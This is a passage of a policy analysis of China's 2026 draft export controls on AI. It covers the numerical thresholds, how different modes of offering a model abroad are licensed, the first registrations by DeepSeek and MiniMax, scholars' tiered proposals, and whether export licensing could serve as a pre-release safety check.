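For AI, the ministries also give safety as a reason. In a published Q&A on the draft, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could harm national security and "the common security of humanity" if non-state actors or other malicious groups obtained it, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Its biotechnology section would ban exports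 of certain technologies involving disease-causing microbes.

The draft also sets numerical limits for AI. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists three: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities that rank among the top ten in the world. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises the rule as a restriction on models with over 2 trillion parameters.

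It matters a lot whether a model has to pass one of these limits or all of them. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves computing power. Take a model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, as before, the training total is

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴.

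The model's compute is less than a tenth of the limit, but its parameter count is well above the limit for parameters. The model would be restricted if exceeding one limit is enough, but not if a model must exceed all three.

The ranking limit is the strangest from a safety point of view. A model could be tenth in the world when a lab launches it and eleventh a month later, even though it can do the same harm. The commerce ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology away from rivals. It could also make some sense for safety if attackers could use ten better models instead, but not if those ten were closed.

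According to Yuyuan Tantian, a lab also could not export a model that provides services after training on China's "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. The lab would need a licence to export an agent above a certain level of performance, and could not export the agent at all if it was mainly for sensitive uses such as defence or critical infrastructure.

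How a lab offers a restricted model abroad determines what it has to do.

| How the lab offers the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| As a light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the lab's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| As open weights | Automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Ordinary licence |

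The ministry says the lab would get an automatic licence more or less as soon as it applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers.

This order is the reverse of what a safety regulator would want. A lab would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at one foreign bank, and officials could ask who the bank is and what it wants the model for. But the lab would get a licence almost at once if it released the same model to everyone in the world. The order makes more sense as industrial policy, because open release helps Chinese models become a global standard, while a private deal might give one competitor an advantage. Technologies on the banned list presumably can't get an automatic licence, so an open model built to write malware might still be illegal to export.

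### The first registrations

Most of this was still a proposal when the public comment period ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue is known to have appeared by early December. But exporters already had to register the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, because Announcement No. 48 requires it from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect.

A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list. It then reports its own details, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement doesn't mention safety tests among the main information required. These requirements also fit an open release poorly, since the recipient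 could be anyone and the price is zero.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first labs known to register. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval. Yuyuan Tantian, the source of the news, said only, in Chinese, that the two labs had smoothly completed registration and then gone ahead with open release and licensing abroad. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeats this weaker wording. Registration notifies the ministry of an export without implying, as approval would, that anyone has judged it acceptable.

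The dates also make a serious safety review unlikely. Yuyuan Tantian published the news on 22 October, six days after the requirement took effect, so both labs finished registering in less time than the hypothetical ten-day test. Yuyuan Tantian didn't name the technologies they registered. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 the day after the announcement and DeepInfer, its software for running models, three days after that, so either could have been among them.

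State media presented the registrations as reassurance. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the CCTV account as telling AI companies to carry on with their commercial plans. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the flow of models, although it isn't doing so.

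### Chinese proposals for tiers

Several Chinese scholars want the state to regulate open models according to how dangerous they are. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at the court roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

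Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make components of a biological or chemical weapon, or whose published parameters could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The list is much closer to frontier safety than the draft catalogue because it is based on what a model can do for an attacker rather than on its size. It could be too broad, however, because almost every good coding model can find some vulnerabilities. Unless the state set a threshold for that ability, the ban would cover most of the models that Chinese labs now release openly.

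The ministries' draft catalogue adopts something like Chen's tiers, with free, restricted and banned technologies. But because an open release gets an automatic licence, the catalogue leaves out the security assessment that would require frontier models to be tested.

### Whether an export rule could become a safety gate

The export rule has a clear advantage over the CAC's filing system because it can apply to each new set of weights, including those of a model that a lab offers only abroad. It would also have legal force, unlike TC260's Framework, and its numerical limits would restrict it to a small number of models.

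The commerce ministry could give automatic licences under the rule only to labs that submit an outside dangerous-capability evaluation. Labs would probably accept this. In the hypothetical above, publishing the weights leaves the lab 35 million yuan better off, and a staged ten-day test costs 12 million. Even if the test brought no benefit, the lab would still gain 23 million by testing and publishing, so the rule wouldn't push it to withhold the weights.

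Yuyuan Tantian points out that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips but that testing its safety takes far fewer, so research institutes and government departments can do it. The account uses this to defend open weights against the American view that only the leading labs can judge the risks. It is also part of the argument for testing models before release, because Beijing can't easily say that such testing is too expensive.

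One objection to using export controls to review open models for safety is that the ministry has other aims. Trade officials are used to asking whether an export helps a rival, so they could approve a dangerous model because similar ones already exist, or refuse a harmless one because it is too valuable. They would also need experts to judge the tests. And if the reviews slowed open releases, they would conflict with Xi's promises to share AI with developing countries.

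Any export rule would also leave many risks unaddressed. A criminal abroad could still use a restricted model through an API, and a lab could use a dangerous model internally. A small model that was unusually good at biology might stay below all the numerical limits.

The rule could make labs less open about safety. If strong cyber abilities bring a model under the licence for vulnerability-finding technology, a lab has a reason not to look for those abilities, or not to publish what it finds. Publishing cyber scores, as Zhipu did for GLM-5.3, would then carry a legal risk as well as a commercial benefit. Foreign testing could also become harder, because officials might treat giving an unreleased model's weights to an evaluator in Britain or the United States as licensing technology for use abroad. Cheung and Wang report that officials at the July meetings suggested treating leaks of AI technology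 as an offence under the National Security Law, which would make labs even more nervous about sharing weights. API access would avoid the problem but allow only shallower tests.

Whether Beijing restricts the release of open models may depend on whether Chinese or foreign targets are harmed first. Webster argues that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they must have found the risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to. An open model released in Hangzhou is available to people attacking Chinese power grids as well as American ones. If such an attack happened in China, the ministries could end automatic licences for the most dangerous open models by revising a catalogue, without waiting for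 an AI law.
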